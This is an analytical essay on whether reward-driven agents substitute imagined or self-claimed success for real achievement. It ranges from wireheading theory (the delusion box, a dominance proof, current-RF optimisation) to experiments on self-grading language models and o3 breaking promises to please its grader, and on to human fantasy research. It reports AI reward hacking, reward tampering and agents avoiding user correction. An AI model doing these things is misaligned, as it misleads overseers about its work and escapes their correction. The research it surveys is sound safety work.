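# Can agents that reward themselves through imagination substitute fantasy for action?

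## What does it mean to be rewarded by imagining?

Imagined reward is the reward an agent gets from picturing something that has not happened, such as an outcome or someone's approval. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to pursue a goal, such as a person, an animal, or a language model working on a task. People often get imagined reward when they daydream about a job offer or applause. Some AI systems now get something comparable because engineers train them in simulations or let them grade their own work. The worry is that such an agent might settle for imagining success instead of acting to achieve it. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, raised this concern about people in *The Society of Mind* (1986), his book on how a mind could arise from many small mindless parts. He wrote that if people could deliberately take over their own pleasure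 systems, they could enjoy the feeling of success without achieving anything, a prospect he called "the end of everything".

Minsky thought that human minds mostly escape this danger, but the role of pleasure in learning helps explain why he feared it. In *Attachments and Goals*, a draft chapter of his later book *The Emotion Machine*, a child named Carol tries to fill a cup. Her disappointment when a fork fails helps her learn not to use it again, and her satisfaction when a spoon works teaches her to use it next time. She can learn this way without a teacher, but it depends on her feeling satisfied only when the method works. If she could feel satisfied at will while still using the fork, she would have no reason to try the spoon.

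### Reward, value and an exam

In learning theory, reward is the signal that strengthens whatever thought or behaviour came just before it. This signal occurs inside the head, so for a student who wants to pass a chemistry exam in June, the certificate is not a reward. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to motivate future AI systems that work like brains, similarly writes in *Social drives 1* (2025) that cheese is not a reward, though eating it will probably set off reward signals in a hungry mouse. In an AI system, reward is a number that training maximises, and the reward function is the rule that determines how much reward each event yields. Byrnes locates the human equivalent of this function in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) separates from the parts of the brain that learn during a lifetime, such as the cortex.

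Value is an agent's estimate of the total future reward from a state or plan. When the student chooses between a practice paper and a film, her exam results are still months away, so she has only value to go on. Byrnes stresses in *Reward Function Design* (2025) that agents who plan ahead generally judge a plan by its learned value, and that the reward they later receive corrects the estimate. Value and reward can differ. Many people refuse an addictive drug that would give them a great deal of reward, because taking it seems like a bad plan to them.

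The reward prediction error is the difference between the reward received and the reward expected, and it drives learning. Score a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, and suppose the student puts her chances at 60 per cent, so that her value estimate is 0.6. A pass then gives an error of +0.4 and a fail gives −0.6. Errors also occur before the exam, whenever her estimate moves. In the standard formula, from a method called temporal-difference learning, the error at each step is

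δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the value of the state she was in, V(s′) is the value of the state she is in now, and γ is the discount factor on future value, which we can set to 1 here. If a good mock result raises her estimate from 0.6 to 0.8, the error is +0.2, even though the real exam is still weeks away.

A daydream could do the same if it moved her estimate. Suppose an evening of picturing success raises it from 0.6 to 0.9, a gain of +0.3 for no work. The error on results day is then only +0.1 if she passes and −0.9 if she fails. The errors add up to +0.4 for a pass and −0.6 for a fail, the same totals as without the daydream, because the middle estimate cancels out. So a rise in expectation alone gives her no extra reward over the whole episode. This holds only if she gets a result. A student who keeps putting off the exam can keep the 0.3 for as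 long as nothing tests her estimate. Otherwise, any lasting reward from imagining has to come from a reward function that responds to the imagining itself or from a verdict that the agent controls.

The last basic term is the world model, an agent's learned simulator of what would follow from its actions. The student uses hers when she predicts that skipping the chapter on acids would leave her stuck on a third of the paper. People do this with little effort. Minsky writes in *Levels of Mental Activities*, another draft chapter of *The Emotion Machine*, that anyone who asks "What would happen if" or expresses a hope or a fear is imagining things that have not yet appeared.

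### Planning, enjoying and believing

Suppose the student pictures herself opening the results and reading that she has passed. An onlooker could not tell which of three things she is doing. She may be choosing a plan by working back from the good result to what she must revise tonight. She may simply be enjoying the picture. Or she may be starting to believe that she is almost certain to pass. The three differ in their effects. Planning changes what she does next, belief changes how she would bet on the result, and enjoyment may change only her mood.

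Robert Nozick's experience machine is an extreme case of being rewarded by a false belief. The University of Notre Dame's teaching page *The Experience Machine* describes a person floating in a tank while neuropsychologists stimulate her brain. She thinks she is writing a great novel and does not know about the tank. The daydreaming student, by contrast, knows she has not passed and will say so if asked. This difference matters for any remedy, because a bad mock result can correct a false belief, but enjoying a daydream involves no mistake to correct. A student may know her chances exactly and still spend the evening daydreaming. Nozick also concluded that people seem to value doing certain things, over and above the experience of doing them. If he is right, most people do not regard their own internal reward as all they are after.

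Being moved by something imagined is not in itself a sign of trouble, because the feelings it produces can also push a person towards work. Minsky gives an example in *The Conservative Self*, another part of *The Society of Mind*. Bored and sleepy over a problem, he imagined that a competitor, "Professor Challenger", was about to solve it. This gave him a real, angry wish to frustrate Challenger, which kept him working for a while. He needed this indirect method because, as he argues in *Emotional Exploitation*, minds cannot simply switch off sleep or hunger, and animals that could would seldom live to have descendants.

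### A test for fantasy substitution

Fantasy substitution occurs when an agent's internal reward holds steady or rises because it imagines or claims success, while its real achievement falls on a measure it cannot influence. This definition is useful because a researcher could check whether an agent meets it.

Each part of this definition excludes a case. A student who drops chemistry for the piano and feels better has not substituted fantasy for action, since her reward comes from the piano. Neither has a student who despairs and stops working, because her reward falls along with her results. If a student marks her own practice papers, those marks cannot count as the measure of her achievement. "Falls" can mean falling below her own earlier results, but a similar student who does not daydream is a better comparison, because a student who stays at the same level when she should have improved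 has also lost something.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) distinguishes the intended reward, R*, from the implemented reward, R̃. Wireheading means raising the reward signal by acting on its source or its measurement instead of on the task. The intended reward depends on the true state of the world and represents what the designer wants. The implemented reward depends only on what the agent observes, and it is the only one the agent optimises. In this notation, fantasy substitutes for action when imagined or claimed success maintains or raises R̃ while R* falls.

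A researcher can often plot both an AI system's internal reward and its achievement, given a trustworthy measure of the task. This is harder with people, because psychologists can easily collect a student's exam marks but have to infer her internal reward from what she reports or how hard she works. Evidence about people will therefore tend to be more reliable for achievement than for reward.

### Where imagined success can enter

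How prone an agent is to substituting fantasy for action depends on where its reward comes from. Of the four arrangements distinguished here, only two directly reward an agent for imagining or claiming success. In one, the reward function also responds to the agent's thoughts, and in the other, the reward is the agent's own verdict on whether it succeeded.

The safest arrangement in this respect uses imagination only for planning and takes its reward from outside. A student imagines following two revision timetables and picks one, but her reward depends on the mark the exam board gives her. Imagined success can mislead her only by distorting her forecast. She may overrate the lazier timetable, but the result will correct her, and by the arithmetic above her optimism earns her nothing in the end. However, the correction comes only after she has carried out the plan. Byrnes points out in *Reward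 Function Design* that for some plans this is too late, and his examples are an AI that copies itself out of the laboratory and one that edits its own reward function.

Byrnes proposes that the human reward function responds to thoughts as well as to actions and the state of the world. He uses the word "behaviorist" for reward functions that depend only on visible actions and the state of the world. Almost all reward functions in the technical literature are of this kind, with a few exceptions such as rewards for curiosity. Human reward is different. For example, suppose an important person says something confusing to you, and an hour later you realise that it was a compliment. The reward arrives when you realise this, though nothing in the world has changed except your understanding.

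*Social drives 1* uses the example of a spider to explain why evolution might build a brain this way. Genes can specify a detector for a big spider in plain view, but not for one that you can't see but have good reason to think is nearby. If only visible spiders produced negative reward, you could feel better by closing your eyes, and you would soon learn that unseen spiders are fine. So the circuitry that produces reward must generalise from spiders you see to spiders you are only thinking about. The same generalisation would let an imagined pass yield some of the reward of a real one. Imagined praise would also be rewarding, through what Byrnes calls Approval Reward, a proposed innate reward for being thought well of by people you like or admire.

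Sympathy shows how being rewarded by thoughts can go wrong. According to Byrnes, the thought of a friend's suffering is unpleasant even when the friend is far away. This gives people a motive to help, but an equal motive to think about something else or find reasons to believe the friend is fine. Someone who does either of these feels better while the friend still suffers, which resembles fantasy substitution, with relief instead of pleasure as the reward. Byrnes is puzzled that people ever keep their attention on a suffering friend. The brain circuit he proposes is a hypothesis, and much of his case rests on everyday examples, but it is much harder to dispute that thoughts alone can feel good or bad.

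An agent that trains on imagined experience faces a different risk. Engineers fit a world model to records of a real environment, then let a policy, the rule that picks the agent's actions, practise inside the model. The student's equivalent is a book of practice questions with an answer key. If the key contains mistakes, she will learn them, score 95 per cent at home and fail the real exam. Her reward is imagined in the sense that she learns from successes that never happened. But she gets marks only for her answers, not for imagining, and somebody else wrote the key. The agent's imagined successes come from errors in the model, and scoring well by using those errors is called model exploitation. More practice with the same key will not help, and may well entrench the mistakes, until somebody checks the key against real papers.

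A student whose allowance depends on marks she gives herself can earn more by learning chemistry or by marking generously, and marking generously is quicker. Africa and Ting gave language models the same choice. The model wrote an answer and then graded it between 0 and 1, and the grade was its reward. When the task was to summarise news articles in a sentence, the reward for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, soon reached about 0.95, while its accuracy, measured by overlap with reference summaries, stayed near 0.05. The same model reached an accuracy of about 0.20 when its reward was an outside score.

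This is fantasy substitution by the test above, but that verdict depends on comparing the two runs, because accuracy in the self-graded run stagnated rather than falling from an earlier high. The training method helps explain why accuracy stayed low. It subtracts a running average of past rewards from each new reward, which is roughly similar to the prediction error. Once nearly every grade is close to 1, the difference is close to zero, so training barely changes the summaries. The word "fantasy" fits loosely, since the model only had to output a high number and did not need to picture a good summary. It was claiming success more than imagining it. Self-grading also does not always stop a model from doing the task. Mistral-7B, another small model, inflated its grades on single-digit arithmetic but still got about three-quarters of the sums right.

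## Must a reward-driven agent prefer imagined success?

Mistral-7B did not need to get its sums right, because its reward depended only on the grade it gave itself. Perhaps an agent that rewards itself can still do real work, or perhaps the model would have stopped doing it after more training. Ring and Orseau argued for the second possibility in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). If an agent always does whatever brings it the most reward, and it can get the reward without the work, then it will skip the work once it is intelligent enough to notice that it can. The conclusion follows from the premises, and the central step has a short proof. The disagreement is over the premises, mainly whether real agents choose actions by expected reward.

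### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau imagine a device, the delusion box, that sits between the world and an agent's senses. At every step the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a small program, d, to the box. If the world produces the observation oᵉ, the agent receives

o = d(oᵉ)

The program initially passes everything through unchanged. The agent can replace it with one that turns every results slip into a pass, or one that sets the reward reading to 1 whatever the agent has done. The box represents any such shortcut, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers the reward.

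Ring and Orseau consider what four very capable agents would do with such a box. All four are variations on AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run in full. AIXI considers every computable world that fits its experience so far and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Utility here is the score an agent gives to a history of actions and observations, and the four agents differ mainly in what earns a high score.

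The reward-seeking agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it programs the box to make that number 1. Only doubt about whether the box exists can hold it back. Let p be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects per step without using it. Trying the box is worth at least p per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most p·r̄ + (1 − p), even if we generously assume that honest work earns full reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

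p > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that averages 0.5 on the real task has to be two-thirds sure that the box exists before it switches, and one that averages 0.9 has to be about 91 per cent sure. Doing well at the real task delays the switch but does not prevent it, because Ring and Orseau assume that exploration can raise p as high as necessary.

The goal-seeking agent scores 1 the first time its observations pass some test, and each step of delay halves the value of that score. It programs the box to produce the shortest sequence of observations that passes the test. If the real route takes ten steps and the faked sequence takes three, the box is worth trying when p exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 128. Having a goal instead of a reward signal does not protect this agent, because it uses its observations to judge whether it has reached the goal.

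The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It would often be wrong about the real world, which is complicated, so it has the box output something trivial, such as an endless string of zeros. The knowledge-seeking agent instead seeks observations that rule out as many theories of the world as possible. It learns nothing about the world behind the box from output it wrote itself, so it has no lasting use for the box. Ring and Orseau suggest that such an agent may be the best basis for a general AI, but this seems to give up a lot to avoid delusion, since people mostly want machines for things other than curiosity.

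The reward-seeking agent uses the box to change only its reward and still sees everything else accurately, while the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite their observations and so can no longer see their real surroundings. If a reward-seeking agent with the box can also lose its own code, it comes to behave like an agent whose only task is survival, so satisfying itself doesn't necessarily make it passive.

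### A proof that manipulation wins

Ring and Orseau offer "arguments" for most of these claims and reserve the word "proof" for stricter reasoning. Africa and Ting proved a version of the reward-seeking case. Their agent receives an implemented reward between 0 and 1, and it has a manipulating action that can directly change the observations behind that reward. They make three assumptions:

1. Manipulating yields an expected reward of 1, whatever the state of the world.
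2. Any honest action yields an expected reward of at most r, where r is less than 1.
3. The agent can manipulate in every state.

Start with an agent that manipulates at every step. With a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, it collects

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

No step can give a reward greater than 1, so this total is the highest achievable value from every state.

Now suppose the agent takes one honest action and afterwards does whatever is best. The honest action yields at most r. Everything after it is worth at most 1 / (1 − γ), discounted by one step, so

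value of working now ≤ r + γ / (1 − γ)

If the agent manipulates now and afterwards does whatever is best, it gets

value of manipulating now = 1 + γ / (1 − γ)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

value of manipulating now − value of working now ≥ 1 − r

Since r is less than 1, the difference is always positive, so manipulation yields more reward. If honest work yields at most 0.8 per step, the agent misses out on at least 0.2 with each honest step. At a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that never manipulates misses out on at least 2 of a possible 10 in total discounted reward.

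Patience, represented by γ, favours hard work only when working now increases later reward. γ drops out under these assumptions because the agent can already get full reward for ever from any state, so work cannot add to it.

This also shows where the proof is fragile. Suppose a student's parents pay her an allowance according to marks she gives herself, but stop paying if she fails the year. The third assumption is then false, because studying some chemistry protects the marks she can give herself later, and a patient student may study that much. The second assumption fails if real success sometimes earns as much reward as manipulation. A language model that grades itself comes close to meeting all three assumptions, because it can give itself a score of 1 after any answer.

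The lemma also describes only the best policy for a given reward. It doesn't show that a learner will find that policy, or that a trained agent is still trying to maximise the reward.

### How close is this to imagining?

A student who daydreams about passing changes her thoughts but not her sensory inputs, so she still sees an unopened textbook. The daydream is rewarding only if her reward function responds to thoughts, as Byrnes believes the human one does. If it does, she is in much the same position as an agent with a delusion box, because she can set something that determines her reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) call the general problem RF-input tampering (RF stands for reward function). The agent leaves the function unchanged but feeds it misleading information about the world.

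Neither agent has to be fooled. The reward-seeking agent in Ring and Orseau's argument knows that it is using a delusion box. Hibbard makes a related point in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012). When he watches a film, he knows that the events he sees are not happening, so they change his picture of a make-believe world and not of the real one.

Imagining fits the third assumption of the lemma better than the box does, since a person can daydream almost anywhere without equipment. But it fits the first assumption badly, because imagining a results slip presumably gives the student only part of the reward that the slip itself would. If real success can give more reward than imagined success, the lemma no longer applies, and we have to compare total rewards.

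### When real success pays more

Suppose a project takes five steps. Each of the first four costs the agent 1 in reward, because the work is tedious, and the fifth pays 20. Then the next project starts, and so on for ever. With a discount factor of 0.9, one project is worth this much at its start:

−1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.729 + (0.6561 × 20) ≈ 9.68

Each project begins five steps after the one before, so each is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, times as much as its predecessor. The whole series is worth

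9.68 / (1 − 0.59) ≈ 23.6

If imagining gives a reward of x at every step forever, its discounted return is x / (1 − 0.9), or 10x. Imagining therefore has the higher return if x is more than about 2.36.

Work yields an average reward of 3.2 a step (16 over five steps), but an agent can prefer imagining even when it yields much less, because imagining is rewarded immediately and the 20 for work comes only after four steps of drudgery. The size of this advantage depends on the agent's patience, which did not matter in the lemma. At a discount factor of 0.99, imagining has to yield about 3.12 a step to match work. At 0.5, the project is not worth starting even if the alternative is to do nothing and get no reward.

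Whether the agent prefers imagining also depends on how far along it is in a project. Suppose imagining gives a reward of 3 per step, for a total of 30. An agent about to begin a project would get about 27.4 by completing it and then imagining for ever, so it does better to start imagining straight away. An agent that has already done the first step would get about 31.6 by completing the project first, so it carries on. The agent therefore finishes any project it has already started but never begins another.

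Much depends on whether the imagined reward lasts "for ever". If it fades with repetition, the total may be far less than ten times the first reward.

### Judging a plan by present goals

So far the agent has preferred whichever future contains the most reward. It could instead judge each future by its current standards. Suppose the student considers spending all of May daydreaming, and her world model correctly predicts that she would feel wonderful and fail chemistry in June. The plan scores well if she judges it by how she would feel, but badly if she judges it by whether she would pass, because her predicted satisfaction then doesn't count.

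Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, write the two kinds of agent side by side. Let B(s|a) be the probability, by the agent's own lights, that action a leads to state s, and B(r|s) the probability that it then observes reward r. The reward agent picks the action that maximises

Σ B(s|a) · B(r|s) · r

The utility agent has a function u that scores states of the world, and it maximises

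Σ B(s|a) · u(s)

The observed reward r does not appear in the second formula, so the utility agent gains nothing by altering it. If a chess player scores 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and wins 60 per cent of its games, honest play is worth 0.2 to the reward agent, while rigging its sensors to report a win is worth 1. To the utility agent, rigging the sensors and losing on the board is worth −1. Everitt and Hutter add that only the reward agent would enter Nozick's experience machine.

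Several researchers have proposed that an agent should judge possible futures by its current values. Jürgen Schmidhuber needed this idea in 2007 for a hypothetical agent that could rewrite any part of its own code, and Daniel Dewey's 2011 version is called observation-utility maximisation. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, uses it to explain why he is not a methamphetamine addict. His world model predicts that the drug would change his motives until he stopped valuing his health and his wife. That future looks terrible to him because he judges it by what he cares about today.

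Everitt and colleagues call the principle current-RF optimisation, and illustrate it with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The agent can reach and flip two settings that determine whether rocks and diamonds earn +1 or −1. The user wants diamonds only. An agent that maximises future reward flips the settings so that both earn +1, then collects everything. An agent that judges the future by its current reward function has no reason to flip them, because it would still score any rocks it collected later by the current settings.

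One drawback is that the agent may avoid correction. In the same example, the agent's initial settings wrongly reward rocks, and the user will correct them if the agent passes by. An agent that foresees the correction will walk around the user, because by its present standards the correction would make its future self do the wrong thing. Everitt and colleagues also describe a variant that plans as though its goals will never change. It neither flips the settings nor avoids the user, but it may end up in situations where it cannot achieve a goal it receives later.

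Judging plans by present goals solves what Abram Demski, in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), calls the "easy problem of wireheading", but it doesn't solve the problem of the delusion box. Demski's example is an agent that should build bridges and checks its success through a camera. Because its goal concerns what the camera shows, the agent can keep that goal, judge every plan by it, and still play a video of bridge-building to the camera.

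Hibbard's remedy is to compute utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of the world from everything it has done and seen, then scores that model instead of the observations. He gives the example of his dogs, who are out of sight, though he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. Their happiness is one of the things he wants. A box that showed him happy dogs would not make them happy, and it would stop him from finding out if something was wrong, so he has a motive to avoid it.

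I find this account of how an agent could resist persuasive, but Hibbard supports it with worked examples, not a general proof. It also requires the designer to describe the goal in terms that will match something in a model the agent has yet to learn, and the description may match nothing. According to Everitt and colleagues, the reward function must also read the agent's beliefs correctly, and the agent's observations must sometimes reveal whether the task is getting done. Hibbard grants that the agent needs an accurate model, but replies that an agent without one has simpler problems, and he compares it to a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

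An agent that imagines must also keep its beliefs separate from its daydreams, as Hibbard does with films, because both are inside its head. If vividly imagining that she passes raises the student's estimate that she will pass, scoring her beliefs will again favor imagined success. And if she currently wants only to feel satisfied, judging plans by her current goals will favor the daydream. So an agent can care about results, but the argument doesn't guarantee that it will.

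### Learning the goal from the reward

In the chess example, someone had already defined winning. Nobody can do this for a vague task such as making people happy, so designers usually let the agent learn what they want from the rewards they give it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that such an agent may learn the wrong goal. If we send a large reward to show that something in the world pleased us, the agent may conclude that we were pleased by sending the reward. No observation can refute this, because whenever we reward a good result, we also send a reward. An agent that draws this conclusion can care about its goal, judge plans by its present standards, and still want to take control of its rewards.

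Demski finds the same difficulty in agents that learn from labelled examples. The concept "what humans label as a bridge" always fits the examples at least as well as "a bridge" does. More examples do not help, because nobody can label the same thing as both a bridge and not a bridge.

Everitt and Hutter propose restricting what the agent may do while it learns. The agent forecasts both the reward its sensors will report and what the reward ought to be, given its current beliefs about the goal. It may take only actions for which the two forecasts agree. If it rigs the chess sensor, it can be nearly certain of seeing a 1, though it may believe the position has only an even chance of being a win. The forecasts disagree, so it may not rig the sensor. Everitt and Hutter compare this with looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look should not change your opinion about whether there is any milk,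 though seeing some should, and putting a picture of milk in front of your eyes breaks this rule.

The rule would forbid the student from spending her evening on an activity if she could predict that it would raise her estimate of passing without changing her chances. That seems right to me. But the rule works only if the agent starts with sensible beliefs about possible goals, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to supply them.

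### Do trained agents want reward?

Most AI systems today work differently from both agents in Everitt and Hutter's formulas. Training adjusts a network so that whatever it did before a reward becomes more likely, and any goals the network has are by-products of this. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that reward will therefore usually shape an agent's goals without itself being the goal.

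In Turner's example, a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and a person presses a reward button each time it succeeds. The reward arrives while the robot is dealing with rubbish, so training strengthens its tendencies to notice rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin. Later the robot learns about the button and could press it itself. It doesn't, because its existing motives are about rubbish and it can foresee that pressing the button would make it care about buttons. This is the same refusal as in Hibbard's methamphetamine example, except that nobody designed this robot to judge plans by its present goals.

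Turner argues that training that selects for high reward need not produce agents that pursue reward, just as evolution selected for leaving descendants but did not produce animals that think about little else. The theorems showing that learning algorithms find the best policy don't settle the matter either, because they require the agent to try everything, which for a person would eventually include cocaine.

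I think Turner's argument is weaker for imagined reward than for a reward button. The argument depends on the agent not trying the shortcut before its other motives have formed, so Turner advises keeping the button away from a young agent. But nobody can keep an agent away from its own thoughts, and if picturing success is rewarding, a learner will come across this early and often, by accident.

An experiment with small simulated agents shows what a cheap source of satisfaction can do to a learner. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, set agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They also had three needs, for new views, for picking things up and for opening things, which grew over time, and any fall in these needs earned reward. In some runs one extra action reset all three needs to zero. This could never earn much. If D is the total need, each step pays the amount by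 which D falls, and over an episode the payments add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … = D₀ − D_T ≤ 0.75

because D starts at 0.75 and cannot go below zero. On all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, some way of solving the task paid more than this. The best plan was to press the reset once or twice and still go to the goal.

The agents did not learn this plan. They learned the task in 2 of 80 runs with the reset available, against 71 of 80 without it. So a learner can lose real achievement to self-made satisfaction even when achievement brings more reward, and the bad outcome does not require the conditions of the dominance lemma. Still, I would not say that these agents preferred satisfaction, because they kept choosing among their seven actions almost at random. They seem never to have started learning, rather than to have become addicted. In the setting where Metoyer tried it, a penalty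 of 0.1 for each reset was enough for the agents to learn the task in every run.

### Evidence that some models seek reward

The main counterargument to Turner is that training can favor thoughts about reward itself. *Physics of RL* argues that patterns of thinking that go with high reward become more common, and that thinking about how to get reward goes with high reward in almost any task. Tendencies specific to rubbish, by contrast, help only in tasks that involve rubbish. A model trained on thousands of different tasks may do better with the single habit of working out what the grader will reward, because that habit helps in all of them.

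Turner has since conceded part of this. The original argument assumed that an agent begins training with no concept of reward, so training has no thoughts about reward to strengthen. But language models have read a great deal about reward before this kind of training begins. Turner still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a system that reliably chooses a higher reward signal over finishing a task.

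In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A model that aims to please its grader will usually act like one that aims to do what its developers intend, so the researchers gave two copies of the model opposite beliefs by training them on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other's, the roles are reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

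They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. In tests of coding style, the models' readiness to side with the grader also rose over training, while their readiness to side with other authorities changed comparatively little, which suggests they were not just becoming more obedient generally.

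*Greed Is Learned* (Che and Wu, 2026) reports a similar result for models shown their payoff on a display, such as a balance or a score. Models trained with the display sacrificed the real task to raise the displayed number, and they kept trying to raise it when the researchers tied it to something else. Models that had never seen the display kept doing the real task.

These results make it hard to claim that reward never becomes a target, but they don't show that the models want reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues say that their measure cannot distinguish a model that values the grader's approval from one that uses approval to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible as reward-seeking itself.

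An agent that seeks reward will substitute fantasy for action only if it can also supply the reward itself. A model that seeks its grader's approval still has to do something the grader will approve of. Similarly, a student who cares only about marks may write whatever she thinks the examiner wants to read, but she still has to write it, because imagining a good mark won't get her one.

### What decides the matter

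A reward-driven agent therefore need not prefer imagined success. The preference follows from the reward alone only if imagining produces reward, that reward is large enough and lasts long enough, and the agent chooses plans by the reward it expects rather than by how it believes they will affect things it already cares about. In the five-step example, the reward from imagining had to exceed 2.36 per step without fading.

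The last of these is the least stable, because learning can change it. The student may reject a plan to daydream through May, since she wants to pass. But if she drifts into a daydream one evening and enjoys it, the reward strengthens the habit, and she drifts a little sooner the next evening. She never has to decide that daydreaming is better than chemistry. Metoyer's agents lost the task without making any such decision or even getting more reward. Whether the same happens to people depends on how strong imagined reward is and how quickly real results correct it, neither of which a proof can settle.

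## Do people who fantasise about success do less to reach it?

Psychologists can study imagined reward by asking people to write down a daydream and say how pleasant it was, then checking months later what they achieved. Gabriele Oettingen, a psychologist at New York University, has worked this way since about 1990. She distinguishes two things that are both called "positive thinking". An expectation is a judgement of how likely a desired outcome is, and people base it largely on how they have done before. A positive fantasy is an idealised picture of the outcome, which a person can enjoy however likely she thinks it is. Conversely, a student may give herself a 90 per cent chance of passing chemistry and still keep picturing herself stuck on the question about acids.

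In the first study, *Expectation, Fantasy, and Weight Loss*, Oettingen and Wadden (1991) followed 25 obese women through a year of weekly group treatment. Before treatment began, each woman rated how likely she was to reach her goal weight. She also finished four incomplete stories about food and weight, and rated how positive and how negative her thoughts had been. In one story, she has just completed the programme and is waiting for a friend she hasn't seen for a year.

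Women with more positive fantasies lost less weight. The correlation was −.34 after 17 weeks and −.31 after a year, when 20 women remained in the study. On a scale from −1 to 1, a correlation of −.34 means that fantasies account for about 12 per cent of the differences in weight loss. The paper's p-values, .05 and .09, are consistent with a one-sided test, which leaves out the possibility that fantasies help. On the usual two-sided test they would be about .10 and .18, so chance could easily have produced either result. Oettingen and Wadden call the findings exploratory. The Wall Street Journal later reported that participants who fantasised about success lost 24 pounds less than "those who refrained from doing so", but nobody in the study was told to refrain.

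An analysis that accounted for starting weight and expectations found a stronger link after a year between positive fantasies and less weight loss, but only among women who doubted that they would succeed. Fantasies had no relation to how many treatment sessions a woman attended. Oettingen and Wadden suspected that fantasies affect unplanned eating instead. In later conversations, some women said they used their gloomy fantasies to rehearse what they would do when somebody offered them food.

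### Equal expectations, different fantasies

Oettingen and Mayer (2002), in *The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future*, repeated the comparison in four other areas of life. They recruited male students in Munich about to look for work, American students with a crush on someone, psychology students two days before a midterm exam, and patients on the day before a hip replacement. The table shows how expectations and fantasies each correlated with one main outcome in each study. The adjusted figures for expectations control for fantasies, and those for fantasies control for expectations.

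| Outcome | People | Delay | Expectation, adjusted | Fantasy, adjusted | Fantasy, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job offers | 40 | 2 years | .41 | −.39 | −.26 |
| Relationship with the crush | 77 | about 5 months | .55 | −.23 | −.10 |
| Improvement in course grade | 117 | 6 weeks | .21 | −.16 | −.10 |
| Movement of the new hip | 51 | 2 weeks | .27 | −.43 | −.37 |

Expectations predicted success and fantasies predicted failure in all four, but the adjustment does some of the work. People with high expectations also tend to have positive fantasies, and their good prospects partly hide whatever harm the fantasies do. In the job study, expectations correlated .30 with job offers and .31 with fantasies, so the adjusted figure for fantasies is

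(−.26 − .30 × .31) / √((1 − .30²)(1 − .31²)) ≈ −.39

Among students who rated their chances equally, those with more positive fantasies tended to get fewer job offers. Comparing students with equal expectations is sensible because it keeps the effect of good prospects from being mistaken for a benefit of fantasy. Without that adjustment, though, the links between fantasy and success in romance or grades are very weak. The job study also lost more than half of its original 83 students before the two years ended.

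People who fantasised more also made less effort. They sent fewer job applications (an adjusted correlation of −.40), were less likely to confess their feelings to the person they liked (−.21), and studied less (−.25). In the exam study, the difference in studying statistically accounted for much of the link between fantasies and grades.

Expectations and fantasies probably predicted opposite results because expectations draw more on past performance. A student who has done well before has good reason to expect success, and whatever helped her then will probably help again, even if her optimism doesn't push her to do more. The students who expected to find a good job sent out no more applications than the others, and those who expected romance were hardly more likely to confess their feelings. A fantasy doesn't have to fit a person's record, so it is a much weaker forecast, and its link to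 results comes mainly from its effect on motivation or from whatever led the person to fantasise.

Oettingen and Mayer propose two ways in which fantasies might reduce motivation: people enjoy the success now and so have less reason to work for it, and they don't imagine the obstacles and so don't prepare for them. The hip study gives some evidence on which matters more. Two raters scored how far each patient's written stories idealised recovery. One patient imagined going downstairs without help and walking "easily and quickly to the newspaper stand", while another worried about how to open the door with a cane. Patients who enjoyed their fantasies wrote more idealised stories. But once the researchers took account of how pleasant the fantasies felt, idealised content did not predict a worse recovery, while pleasantness still did. Oettingen and Mayer point out that patients may have left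 their fears out of what they wrote. Taken at face value, the result favours the first explanation, because the pleasantness of a fantasy is the closest these studies come to measuring imagined reward.

### Four experiments on energy

People who have happy daydreams may differ from others in many ways, so only an experiment can show that the daydreaming itself does harm. Kappes and Oettingen (2011) ran four experiments in *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*. They measured energy partly by systolic blood pressure, the peak pressure when the heart beats, which rises when the body prepares for effort.

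In the first experiment, 164 female students spent three minutes imagining themselves in beautiful high-heeled shoes. About half then spent three more minutes imagining everyone admiring them, while the rest questioned whether the shoes were so wonderful. Blood pressure fell by 1.73 millimetres of mercury in the first group and rose by 0.23 in the second. The difference of about two millimetres is small, since individual changes had a standard deviation of about seven. There was also no comparison group that sat quietly, so some of the fall may only be students settling down.

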